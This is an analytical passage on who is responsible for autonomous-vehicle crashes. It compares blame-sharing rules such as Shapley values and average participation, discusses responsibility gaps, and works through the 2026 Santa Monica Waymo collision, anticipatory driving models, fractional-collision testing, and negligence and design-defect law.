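They also doubt that a past total predicts future harm for a fleet in which every car runs the same software. One bad update, or a power cut that knocks out traffic signals across a city, could cause many serious crashes on the same day. Human drivers rarely all fail together. The usual margins of error assume that crashes are independent, so they can be too narrow for such a fleet.

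One argument for judging total harm is that finding fault case by case can lead people to reject a system that saves lives. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region, and a driverless fleet making the same trips would kill 20, including 5 by running red lights. Banning any system that runs red lights would then result in 80 more deaths a year. The best-known estimate of this kind comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* reports RAND's estimate that introducing cars only 10% safer than the typical human driver could prevent about 600,000 US deaths over 35 years. In RAND's modeling, waiting for much safer cars leads to more deaths than it prevents.

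The weak point in that argument is the 10% figure, which would be hard to verify. If human drivers average one death per 74 million miles, a fleet that was 10% safer would have to drive about 25 billion miles before its record showed the difference with 95% confidence. That is more than 90 times what Waymo has driven. A regulator would have to approve the fleet without that evidence, and people on the roads in the meantime would bear the risk if the figure was wrong. In 2018, for example, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian after the program had driven far fewer miles than human drivers average per death.

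Waymo's lead over human drivers is much larger, and for injuries it has already been measured, with an injury-crash rate 5.6 times lower. Koopman and Widen's doubts about measurement date from when robotaxi companies had driven a few million miles each, and they mostly no longer apply to injuries. Koopman and Widen also cite a survey in which people would tolerate automated cars 4 to 5 times as safe as human drivers, though broad acceptance might take a hundredfold improvement.

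Much of the dispute goes away if a finding of fault doesn't have to lead to a ban. In the invented region, the manufacturer could compensate the families of the 5 people killed at red lights and correct the software while the fleet keeps driving. The fleet would still save 80 lives a year, and the correction could save 5 more. Withdrawing the fleet during the repair is a harder choice. Nearly 7 more people would die for each month it was off the road, so the correction would take 16 months to save as many lives as a one-month withdrawal had lost. That calculation assumes that the fault stays as rare as it has been, and a regulator who has just discovered it may have little reason to be sure of that.

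## When other agents are part of the environment

Many crashes involve two drivers, each with a policy. So far the other driver has counted as part of the environment, like ice or a closed tunnel. The five positions first differ on whether that is right.

The reference driver models in Regulation 157 treat the other vehicle as a fixed hazard. Mu and Najib instead compare the crash probability with the lowest that all the agents could have achieved together, so the other driver shares the blame. People who judge total harm don't need to choose between these approaches, because they count a crash whoever contributed to it.

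### The snowy junction

The example of two cars in snow shows how much this choice matters. Braking would fail to stop the westbound car with probability 0.2 and the northbound car with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. Even if both braked, they would still crash with probability 0.12, so the other 0.88 of the risk is excess.

Now we calculate each car's excess risk with the other car's behavior fixed. Given that the northbound car did not brake, the westbound car could have cut the crash probability from 1 to 0.2 by braking, so its excess risk is 0.8. By the same reasoning, the northbound car's excess risk is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. These add up to 1.2, which is more than the total excess risk of 0.88.

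The sum is too large because it double-counts the days when either car alone could have prevented the crash. The table sorts the possible days by what would have happened if both cars had braked, and splits the double-counted days equally between the two cars.

| If both had braked | Probability | Westbound car's share | Northbound car's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the westbound car stops | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
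| Only the northbound car stops | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Both stop | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Neither stops | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Mu and Najib reach the same shares with the Shapley value. If the northbound car brakes, the westbound car's failure to brake raises the crash probability from 0.12 to 0.6, an increase of 0.48. If the northbound car doesn't brake, the westbound car's failure adds 0.8. The westbound car's share is the average, 0.64. For the northbound car, the corresponding increases are 0.08 and 0.4, which average 0.24.

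The two calculations are useful to different people. The westbound car's manufacturer can't make the northbound car brake, so 0.8 is the right estimate of what better braking software would have achieved on that day. An insurer dividing one repair bill needs shares that add up to the whole bill. The Shapley value provides them, assigning about 73% to the westbound car and 27% to the northbound one.

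### Whether the more capable agent should bear more

The two cars did the same thing, but the westbound car's share of the responsibility is more than twice as large because it had the better chance of stopping. Mu and Najib find this intuitive. They suggest that if the northbound car could stop with certainty, it should bear more responsibility than the westbound car, and their formula then gives it 0.6 against 0.4. A car that could not have stopped at all would bear none. This follows from the principle of alternative possibilities, since an agent with more power to prevent a harm is more responsible for failing to prevent it.

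But capability often results from earlier choices. Suppose the northbound car slides easily because its owner has let the tyres wear down, and new tyres would let it stop as well as the westbound car. With new tyres, each car's share would be 0.48. The worn tyres halve the owner's share and raise the other car's to 0.64, even though they triple the unavoidable risk from 0.04 to 0.12.

This problem arises because the calculation starts at the junction, where the worn tyres are already part of the environment. If it starts when the owner decides whether to replace them, new tyres are among the alternatives and the northbound car's share goes back up to 0.48. I would therefore keep the rule that capability increases blame, but apply it to the capability the agent could have had.

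### Rules for sharing blame

Mu and Najib also propose subtracting a multiple of each agent's share of the blame from its reward, so that agents take blame into account when choosing how to act. This works only if an agent's blame goes down when it does better. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, by Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, calls this property *performance monotonicity*. If the other agents' policies stay the same, an agent that switches to a policy with an equal or better result must not receive more blame.

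The Shapley value lacks this property. Suppose the delivery robot proposes the bridge, and a remote supervisor who could send it through the tunnel approves. The excess risk is 8 points. Either could have removed all of it, so each gets 4 points of blame. The manufacturer then makes the robot cross the bridge slowly, which cuts the risk from 10% to 7%, and stops it from asking for approval. The excess risk falls to 5 points, but the robot's blame rises from 4 points to 5 because the supervisor could no longer have changed anything.

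The increase is defensible, since the robot is now the only agent that could have prevented an accident. But it creates a perverse incentive, because a manufacturer that wanted to keep its share of the blame low would choose the more dangerous design, in which a supervisor takes half.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic prove that no rule can avoid this without giving something else up. If a rule must divide exactly the excess among the agents, treat agents with the same influence equally, and assign nothing to an agent who could not have helped, then the split for the robot has to be 4 and 4 before the change and 5 and 0 after it. In their proof, which uses rewards instead of failure probabilities, an agent raises the joint reward from 0 to 0.9 and its blame rises from 1 to 1.1.

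They compare the Shapley value with four other rules:

- **Marginal contribution** treats everyone else as fixed, which gave 0.8 and 0.4 at the junction. It has performance monotonicity.
- **The Banzhaf index** averages what an agent adds over all possible groups of the others, with equal weight for each group. For two agents it equals the Shapley value.
- **Max-efficient rationality** assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than that group could have saved by itself.
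- **Average participation**, their own rule, takes every possible group and works out what it could have saved while everyone else carried on as before. It divides that amount equally among the members who can make a difference, then averages over all the groups.

Suppose three supervisors approve the bridge. The table shows how many of the 8 excess points each rule assigns in total, depending on how many objections were needed to send the robot through the tunnel.

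| Rule | One objection enough | Two needed | All three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Banzhaf index | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 8 | 4.6 | 1.1 |

Marginal contribution assigns three times the correct total when one objection is enough. When two are needed, it assigns nothing, because no supervisor could have changed the result alone. The Banzhaf index assigns too much when two are needed. Each supervisor could tip the result in two of the four possible groups of the others, so each of the three gets half of the 8 points, for a total of 12. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic found much the same pattern in a simulation of four agents that had to coordinate their moves through a graph.

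Average participation never assigns more than the excess, but it can leave most of it unassigned. It also handles the redesigned robot better. The robot's blame falls from 4 points to 3.3, and the other 1.7 points remain unassigned. But if crossing slowly had cut the risk only to 9%, the robot's blame would have risen to 4.7. The rule guarantees that improvement won't raise an agent's blame, but only if the same agents can make a difference before and after the change.

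A second simulation resembles a machine with a supervisor. The machine steers through a grid of hazards and sometimes misjudges them, and the supervisor can override its moves for a small penalty. The supervisor plans with a model of how often the machine acts well, and the researchers varied the model's accuracy. The supervisor got the least blame when its model was correct under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index. Under those last two methods, a supervisor could therefore lower its blame by misjudging the machine.

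### Uncertainty about what the agents did

All these rules require knowing each agent's policy, but investigators may have only an estimate. Suppose the westbound car's log shows that it did not brake, and the northbound car's log is unreadable. If the northbound car didn't brake either, the westbound and northbound cars' shares are 0.64 and 0.24, respectively. If it did brake, they are 0.48 and 0. An investigator who treats the two possibilities as equally likely would assign 0.56 and 0.12, so the northbound car would be assigned some of the blame even if it had braked.

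Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic call a method *Blackstone-consistent* if uncertainty about policies never raises any agent's blame above what it would be with full knowledge. The name comes from the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An investigator can meet this standard by calculating each agent's share under every policy that fits the evidence and using the lowest. At the junction, this gives 0.48 to the westbound car and nothing to the northbound one. If neither car in fact braked, 0.40 of the 0.88 goes unassigned.

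The researchers tested this in both simulations by allowing varying errors in the estimated policies. Shapley shares based on a single best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. A method that assumed the best joint performance consistent with the evidence kept the total blame from being too high, but could still give one agent too much. The Blackstone-consistent method never gave an agent too much, though it assigned less as uncertainty grew. Among the Blackstone-consistent versions of the rules, average participation stayed closest to the blame it would assign with full knowledge, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned none even when the errors were fairly small.

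Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic acknowledge that too little blame can encourage bad behavior. In the junction example, the northbound car's operator also gains from losing the log, so a standard that gives agents the benefit of the doubt needs a separate penalty for failing to keep records.

### Responsibility gaps and diffusion

Sharing excess risk can also assign blame in ways that most people would reject. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic describe a driver who runs a stop sign and could not have avoided the resulting crash by driving differently. The other driver was under the speed limit and would probably have avoided the crash by exceeding it. A rule based only on outcomes gives more blame to the driver who obeyed the law. Excluding speeding from the permitted policies clears that driver, but then neither driver could have prevented the crash, so the rule assigns no blame to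 either.

A *responsibility gap* occurs when no single agent could have prevented an outcome. The opposite is *diffusion of responsibility*, where two or more agents could each have prevented it. An agent could have prevented an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy guaranteed to prevent it whatever the others did.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* illustrates both diffuse responsibility and a responsibility gap with the procedure for launching American Minuteman II missiles. The president gives the order, and two officers must then turn keys 12 feet apart at the same time. If the missiles launch, each of the three could have stopped them, so responsibility is diffuse. If the president gives the order and an officer refuses, there is a gap, because neither officer could have guaranteed a launch alone.

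The order in which people act can create or remove responsibility gaps and diffusion. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, imagine a dance team of Ann, Bob and Charles, which must include a woman and a man in the same color. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose independently and no man matches Ann, nobody could have guaranteed a match, so there is a gap. If Ann chooses first and the others can see her choice, either man could have matched her, so responsibility is diffuse. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible for a failure to match.

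Reordering doesn't always help. In many US states, a death row prisoner gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board acts first and refuses, the governor can't overrule it, and the board could not have guaranteed clemency either. Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking a mechanism for gaps or diffusion is computationally hard, even when each agent acts only once and in a fixed order. An exact check may therefore be impractical for a system with many interacting machines.

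Two theorems show what is needed to avoid responsibility gaps and diffusion when everyone can see all earlier moves. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* proves that a yes-or-no decision has no gaps exactly when it is an *elected dictatorship*, meaning that every possible course of events reaches a point where one agent can secure either outcome. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that when agents act in turn, avoiding diffusion also requires an elected dictatorship. With only two agents, one of them must be able to secure any outcome from the start.

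### A machine and a human supervisor

A robot and its supervisor are two agents acting in turn, so these theorems limit how anyone can divide responsibility between them. Suppose a trip goes ahead only if the robot proposes it and the supervisor then approves it.

| Arrangement | Responsible if the trip goes ahead | Responsible if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | Both | Supervisor after a veto; nobody if the robot never proposed it |
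| Supervisor decides | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Robot decides | Robot | Robot |

If the robot and its supervisor must both agree and the robot leaves urgent medicine at the depot, nobody is responsible for the missed delivery. The other two arrangements remove both problems by making one party's choice irrelevant. Naumov and Tao regard diffusion as generally undesirable because the parties can blame each other in a circle. But requiring agreement, which causes the diffusion, also adds a second safeguard. A wrongful launch is less likely when two officers must each turn a key, and a supervisor who can veto crossing the bridge may prevent accidents that the robot would have had alone. Someone who judges by total harm would accept the diffusion if the veto saved enough people.

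A supervisor who has the final say also needs the information to use it. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* proves a result about yes-or-no decisions where agents are responsible for an outcome only if they knew how to prevent it. If such a decision leaves no responsibility gap, every course of events must include a point where one agent can secure either outcome and knows how to secure at least one of them. A supervisor with an override button but no data on the routes may not meet this condition.

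The gap theorem no longer holds when there are three possible outcomes. Suppose the supervisor rules out one of three routes and the robot chooses between the other two. The supervisor could have ruled out whichever route the robot took, so there is no gap, even though neither party can dictate the route. Responsibility is still diffuse, because the robot could also have chosen differently.

Neither theorem accounts for chance, which limits their use for accidents. At the snowy junction, neither car could have guaranteed safety, because the cars crash 12% of the time even when both brake. The yes-or-no test therefore leaves a responsibility gap, although 88 percentage points of the risk were avoidable. Shapley shares are more informative here because they count a partial chance of preventing harm.

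The Shapley value also assigns the supervisor less of the excess risk when an override is less likely to work. Suppose the supervisor has only a few seconds to act, so an attempt to redirect the robot from the bridge to the tunnel succeeds half the time. The supervisor could have cut the risk from 10% to 6%, while the robot could have cut it to 2% by choosing the tunnel. Of the 8 excess percentage points, the Shapley value assigns 6 to the robot and 2 to the supervisor, compared with 4 each when the override always works. Checking every route also takes time. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) compares each action with an alternative and includes a discounted measure of blame, on the grounds that people often change a system to cut costs or make it more efficient.

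People may not share blame this way. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a person hacked bank accounts after an AI system told them to make money, in one version specifically by hacking. Participants judged the person more of a cause, and more to blame, than the AI. The hacking was deliberate, so this result is weak evidence about accidents. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites conflicting studies of driving. One found that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers made mistakes, while another found that they blamed automated drivers more in every situation it tested. The paper also cites the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator absorbs too much of the responsibility for a machine's failure. This could happen to a supervisor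 with a 2-point share if a court looked only at who had the override button.

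## Whether the agent created the danger it could not avoid

The second point on which the five positions differ is the moment from which an agent's choices count. At the snowy junction, the owner with worn tyres bore less of the blame if the calculation started at the junction than if it started when the owner could still have replaced the tyres. With reference driver models, the calculation starts when a danger appears, while the comparison with the agent's absence starts before the agent sets out. A comparison with the best achievable policy can start at any moment, and people who judge total harm need no starting point.

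The starting point matters most when an agent had no way out at the end but had put itself in that position.

### A child 12 m ahead

Suppose a car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². At a speed of v meters per second, it needs 0.5v + v²/16 meters to stop.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s (27 mph) | 6 m | 9 m | 15 m |
| 8 m/s (18 mph) | 4 m | 4 m | 8 m |

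A child runs into the road 12 m ahead of a car that has no room to swerve. If the car is travelling at 12 m/s, no policy can prevent a collision, and it hits the child at about 7 m/s. At 8 m/s, it would have stopped with 4 m to spare, and any speed up to about 10.4 m/s would have let it stop in time.

Suppose that children run out in front of cars on a school street 100 times in a million trips, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 20 m. A car at 12 m/s hits the 75 who appear less than 15 m ahead, and a car at 8 m/s hits 40. On a parallel street, children run out a tenth as often, so a car at 8 m/s hits 4 in a million trips. The car being assessed takes the school street at 12 m/s and always brakes as well as it can.

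| Choices count from | Fewest collisions achievable | Unavoidable share of the 75 |
|---|---|---|
| The child's appearance | 75 | 100% |
| The choice of speed | 40 | 53% |
| The choice of street | 4 | 5% |
| The decision to operate there at all | 0 | 0% |

These figures assume the car can travel at only two speeds. At 4 m/s it would need just 3 m to stop and would hit 15 children on the school street.

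We can use all the rows together by measuring each choice against the lowest achievable risk, as with the robot on the icy bridge. The choice of street then accounts for 36 of the 75 collisions (40 − 4), the speed for 35 (75 − 40), the decision to operate for the remaining 4, and the braking for none. A manufacturer that calls all 75 unavoidable is right about the braking but leaves out the earlier choices.

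But if we move the start back as far as in the last row, every crash is avoidable, however well the car drives, so we still need a way to tell which early choices were unreasonable. Slowing from 12 to 8 m/s over 100 m of road adds about 4 seconds to each trip, or roughly 1,160 hours over a million trips. That is 33 hours of delay for each collision prevented on the school street, and about 330 hours on the parallel street. A driver who slows down only by the school may therefore be choosing sensibly on both streets. To judge that choice, we have to know how often children run out, which we don't need to know to judge the braking.

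### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo's blog post *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the girl suddenly entered the road from behind a tall SUV, and the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo calculated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

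A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², this difference arises because the human starts braking only about a quarter of a second later.

But the comparison covers only what happened after the girl came into view. The published speeds give a rough idea of how much the approach speed mattered. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Waymo's car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253, so with the same reaction time and braking, it would have stopped in time from any speed up to √253, or 15.9 mph. If the modeled human also started at 17 mph, the figure is √(17² − 14²), or 9.6 mph. A person who approached at 9 mph would therefore have stopped short of the girl, despite reacting more slowly than Waymo's software, assuming she appeared at the same distance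 ahead.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, released its preliminary findings in March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle, went toward its front, and crossed quickly between it and the SUV ahead. She came from the car's left and had reached its front right headlight when the car hit her, so if it had arrived a moment later, it might have missed her without stopping.

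The car was traveling 8 mph below the 25 mph speed limit at that spot, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. By the calculation above, a car still traveling at 15 mph would have stopped in time, though the margin is small and Waymo's speeds are rounded.

None of this shows that driving at 17 mph was careless. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened its own investigation into that question on 28 January. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the issue is whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. The agency also noted a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. It planned to examine how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to the speed limits.

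NHTSA later asked Waymo how its cars recognize school zones and groups of children, and which software decisions led to the collision. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions but not the answers. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

### Caution before the danger is visible

Waymo's comparison starts when the girl came into view. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that a careful and competent driver would have seen the signs of a school drop-off and taken extra care before any child ran out. Models such as NIEON, Waymo's simulated attentive driver, test only whether a vehicle avoids a crash once the conflict is visible. Koopman considers them useful but says they cannot rule out negligence by themselves. He adds that Waymo should arguably have kept its cars away from schools, because it was already being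 criticized for driving past stopped school buses.

In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman suggests that a careful driver might have taken another route. He also notes that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records. His objections therefore cover the car's speed, its route and the decision to operate it. The objection to the route is somewhat persuasive here because, although the passenger had chosen to go to the school, the car was empty when it left and Waymo's software chose the way out.

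Before the NTSB released its findings, Koopman contrasted the careful driver with a robot that drives obliviously at the speed limit. Waymo's car was driving well below the limit. It may have been holding its speed down because of the queue and the children, and then the dispute is about whether 17 mph was slow enough. But if it was speeding up after leaving the 15 mph zone, Koopman's objection applies in full. The video and the software's records could show which it was doing. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video.

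The people who build these models largely agree with Koopman on the principle. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), whose main authors are mostly from Waymo, treats avoiding conflicts as part of good driving. It uses a standard division of driving into three levels: operational (moment-to-moment control), tactical (such as choosing a target speed) and strategic (choosing a route and whether to make the trip). The tactical and strategic levels cover the early choices that Koopman raises.

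Fraade-Blanar and colleagues open with the first death in a US car crash. In New York in 1899, Henry Bliss stepped down from a streetcar and a car hit him. A parked truck had forced the car to pass unusually close to the streetcar. The driver was charged with manslaughter and acquitted. They write that the driver arguably should have expected passengers to step down and slowed before entering the gap. Streetcar drivers already knew that part of the line as a "dangerous stretch" after many accidents that summer.

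Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* (2025) presents NIEON as a benchmark for collision avoidance only, which is one part of this wider idea of good driving. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, uses such a benchmark for conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action. That limit is reasonable for a test of emergency responses, but it becomes misleading when a company uses the result to defend all of its driving in a collision. Even if people agree that good drivers anticipate danger, they can still disagree about how slowly a good driver would have passed that queue.

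### Models of anticipatory driving

A model that chooses its own approach speed could help to answer that. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, built one in a project led from Waymo. Their simulated driver approaches a large parked vehicle at the speed limit of 10 m/s and cannot see whether a pedestrian is behind it. Five times a second, it goes through these steps:

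1. It generates many possible sequences of braking, accelerating and steering for the next 4 seconds.
2. It predicts what it would observe under each sequence, with a pedestrian present in some of the predictions and absent in others.
3. It scores each sequence on two things. One is how well the predictions match its preferences for driving near the speed limit, changing speed gently and staying clear of pedestrians. The other is how much it would learn about what is hidden.
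4. It carries out the first action of the best sequences, then starts again.

The score is called *expected free energy*, and lower is better:

expected free energy = −(expected log probability of the observations under the driver's preferences) − (expected information gain).

The information gain is the average amount by which new observations would change the driver's beliefs. Both terms are in the same units, so the model can trade progress against a better view.

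When the simulated driver assigns a 20% chance to a pedestrian being hidden behind the parked vehicle, it slows down before reaching the vehicle and speeds up again once it can see that nobody is there. If it can also move left within its lane, it does, and sees past the vehicle after about 2 seconds instead of 3. But if it assigns zero chance to a pedestrian being there, even though the true chance is 20%, it keeps to about 10 m/s and stays in the middle of the lane.

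The overconfident driver might react perfectly and still hit a pedestrian because it ignored the 20% chance that one would appear. A test that starts when the pedestrian appears would miss that mistake. Engström and colleagues compare the driver to a novice who has not yet learned how often such things happen, or to a drunk driver.

A tester could place this simulated driver further back on the street in Santa Monica, let it choose its speed, and see whether it hit the girl. The result would depend heavily on the chance that a child is about to run out and on how much weight the driver gives to keeping up its speed. Engström and colleagues chose the 20% for illustration. They also assumed at most one pedestrian, in a known place, who always steps out if present. A fair test for Santa Monica would need data on how often children cross between queuing cars at drop-off time.

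*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) extends the same model to reproduce how people respond to sudden conflicts, including when they react and whether they brake or steer. One model could then simulate a driver during both the approach and the emergency. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses similar methods to control a car, and reports that in simulation the car passed hidden pedestrians more safely than it did under the alternatives tested.

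### The Zoox car-door collision

Six days before the Santa Monica collision, a Zoox robotaxi hit the door of a parked Cadillac in San Francisco. Zoox told Mission Local (2026) that the Cadillac's driver had suddenly opened the door into the robotaxi's path. By the company's account, its vehicle detected the door and took evasive action but could not have avoided hitting it. The driver's manager said the impact smashed the driver's hand, while Zoox said its vehicle did not strike him.

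Koopman again starts earlier. If someone has just parked on a busy shopping street, or is visibly sitting in a parked car, a careful driver might expect the door to open and slow down or move over. It is unclear whether there were such signs, because Zoox said it would share its video with regulators but not the public. According to the AI Incident Database's *Jamel Durden* page, the police opened an investigation and California's Department of Motor Vehicles reviewed the crash.

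Reports also disagree about when the conflict began. Mission Local, relying on the manager's account, says the man was trying to open the door. SFist (2026) reports that the same manager told another newspaper the man was shutting it. In that case the door was already open, and the robotaxi may have had longer to see it and steer clear. Without the video, outsiders cannot tell whether the man or the robotaxi started the conflict.

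### Fractional collisions and who starts a conflict

Some safety tests depend on that distinction. Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional Collisions*, tested the software of their employer, the self-driving company Nuro, by separating conflicts that it started from conflicts that others started. Their method has three main steps:

1. They identify the *initiator*, the road user who starts some surprising behavior that the other, the *responder*, has to act on. Simple rules make the assignment and people check it.
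2. They find the earliest moment when the responder could have recognized the conflict.
3. From that moment, they simulate a range of human responses, with different reaction times and braking, and add up the probabilities of each outcome.

If 20% of the simulated responses end in an injury and 30% in property damage only, the conflict counts as 0.2 injury collisions and 0.3 property-damage-only collisions. Adding these fractions over many conflicts gives an expected number of collisions, even when no actual collision has happened.

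As a check, Roy-Singh and colleagues applied the method to 82 recorded conflicts between human drivers, 17 of which had ended in collisions. It predicted 17.15 collisions. The close match is partly luck, because the method predicted only 12.6 collisions among the 17 conflicts that ended in one, and 4.6 among the 65 that did not. In a second set, which contained far more collisions than near misses, it predicted 79 collisions when there had been 131.

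They then replayed sensor recordings from 250,000 miles of test driving with a version of Nuro's software in control. It started six conflicts that carried some risk of a collision with another vehicle, for an expected total of 0.4 injury-causing and 1.7 property-damaging collisions. In one, the car turned right into traffic and then stopped for no good reason. The simulated drivers behind it avoided a crash 91.5% of the time. The expected total therefore depends on both how often the software creates danger and how well other drivers respond to it.

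Others started 376 conflicts. Roy-Singh and colleagues report that the software improved the collision risk in 96% of these, but it would be more accurate to say that the software did no worse than the modeled human. The modeled human did better in 13 conflicts, and the remaining 363 can include some in which neither would have crashed. A separate test of 205 reconstructed conflicts gives clearer evidence of an improvement. The software had 26 collisions, compared with 103 for the original drivers and an expected 68 for the modeled human.

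Roy-Singh and colleagues say that calling someone the initiator does not mean they were at fault. The label also leaves out what the responder did before the surprise. In Santa Monica, the girl would be the initiator because she ran out. The speed of the car would not count against the car, and if Waymo's figures are right, the collision would count as a case where the software did better than a person.

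The method can also miss a failure to yield. Roy-Singh and colleagues describe a case in which a test car has the right of way, but its safety driver takes over and lets another vehicle go first. In the replay, the software may go ahead instead. The other vehicle follows its recorded path and cannot react, so it drives into the test car's path and counts as the initiator. On the real road, the safety driver had prevented any conflict by yielding.

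The same replay problem can make other vehicles look more aggressive than they were, so the 376 conflicts do not show how often people endanger Nuro's cars. The method also handles only two road users at a time, so it would leave out a driver whose double-parked SUV hides a child from view.

Roy-Singh and colleagues measure how well the software avoids conflicts, using indirect indicators of risk, but keep this separate from the collision totals. On the invented school street, the children would be the initiators in all 75 collisions. Slowing to 8 m/s would prevent 35 of them, but the count of collisions from conflicts the car started would be zero at either speed. To count the 35 against the faster car, a tester would have to let the modeled human choose the approach speed as well as the response.

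## What accountability and safety standards require

A court can judge whether a car approached too fast without simulating a driver, by asking whether a reasonable person would have slowed down. Other legal rules and safety standards also involve a comparison, though few mention a baseline. The comparison determines how much of the delivery robot's risk counts against someone.

### Negligence

The classic definition of negligence comes from *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), in which an English court described it as failing to do what a reasonable person would do, or doing what a reasonable person would not. The waterworks company's pipes could withstand ordinary frosts, but one leaked in an exceptionally cold winter and flooded a house. The company won, even though better precautions could have prevented the flood.

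The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. Under his formula, someone who skips a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

Suppose again that an accident costs $100 and that the tunnel costs $10 more in robot time than the bridge. Suppose also that the road costs $3 more in robot time than the bridge.

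| Route | Extra time | Expected cost of accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Road | $3 | $4 | $7 |
| Tunnel | $10 | $2 | $12 |

Moving from the bridge to the road costs $3 and prevents $6 of harm, so taking the bridge is negligent under Hand's formula. Moving from the road to the tunnel costs $7 and prevents only $2 of harm, so the formula doesn't require it. A careful operator would therefore take the road, and 6 of the bridge's 10 percentage points of risk count against the robot. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows how a reasonable person can leave some avoidable risk.

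The injured person also has to show that taking care would probably have prevented this accident. The bridge fails 2.5 times as often as the road, so the chance that the road would have been safe is at least 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%. A negligence claim therefore uses failure rates to help show that the choice was careless, and a counterfactual to connect that choice to the injury.

### A duty of care for computer drivers

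Koopman and Widen define negligence as failing to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. They want courts to hold a "computer driver" to that duty and to hold the manufacturer responsible for any breach. The test transfers easily to a machine because it concerns conduct rather than state of mind, which is also why the learner driver in *Nettleship v Weston* could not use inexperience as a defence. An injured pedestrian could rely on evidence of how the car moved, just as they could after a crash with a human driver, and would not have to find the fault in its software.

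Koopman adds that companies must be able to show that their cars drive better than people "crash-by-crash", because a good average will not win public acceptance. Taken literally, that is too strict. Suppose a robot always uses the tunnel and has 20 accidents in a thousand trips. If accidents on the two routes have independent causes, the careful operator, who takes the road, would have avoided about 19 of them. The robot would look worse than the operator in nearly every accident, although it is half as likely to fail. A negligence test avoids this mistake if the court first asks whether the choice was careful, given what the robot could have known, and only then whether another choice would have prevented the accident.

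A human duty of care is too lenient in other cases, because a manufacturer can meet it with software that reacts no faster than a person. Product liability can still apply to such a design.

### Defective design

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of US law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. An autonomous system's design includes its policy, so the alternative design can be a counterfactual policy. This test resembles the comparison with the best achievable policy, but it is limited to policies that a manufacturer could reasonably have built, which can be better than any human driver.

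At the prices above, a route planner that chooses the road is a reasonable alternative, but one that always chooses the tunnel probably is not. The result is again 6 points, though it would be 8 if a software change made the tunnel as quick as the road.

Under the *Restatement*'s commentary, an alternative design that prevents the crash in question is not enough if it creates equal or greater dangers elsewhere. This limits how useful some tests for avoidable failures are. Calò and colleagues' search may find planner settings that prevent one crash but cause another. AIProbe's planner can undo fatal mistakes in its simulator, so a plan it finds is not a design that a manufacturer could sell. A claimant would have to show that the alternative lowers overall risk across the full range of situations the product encounters.

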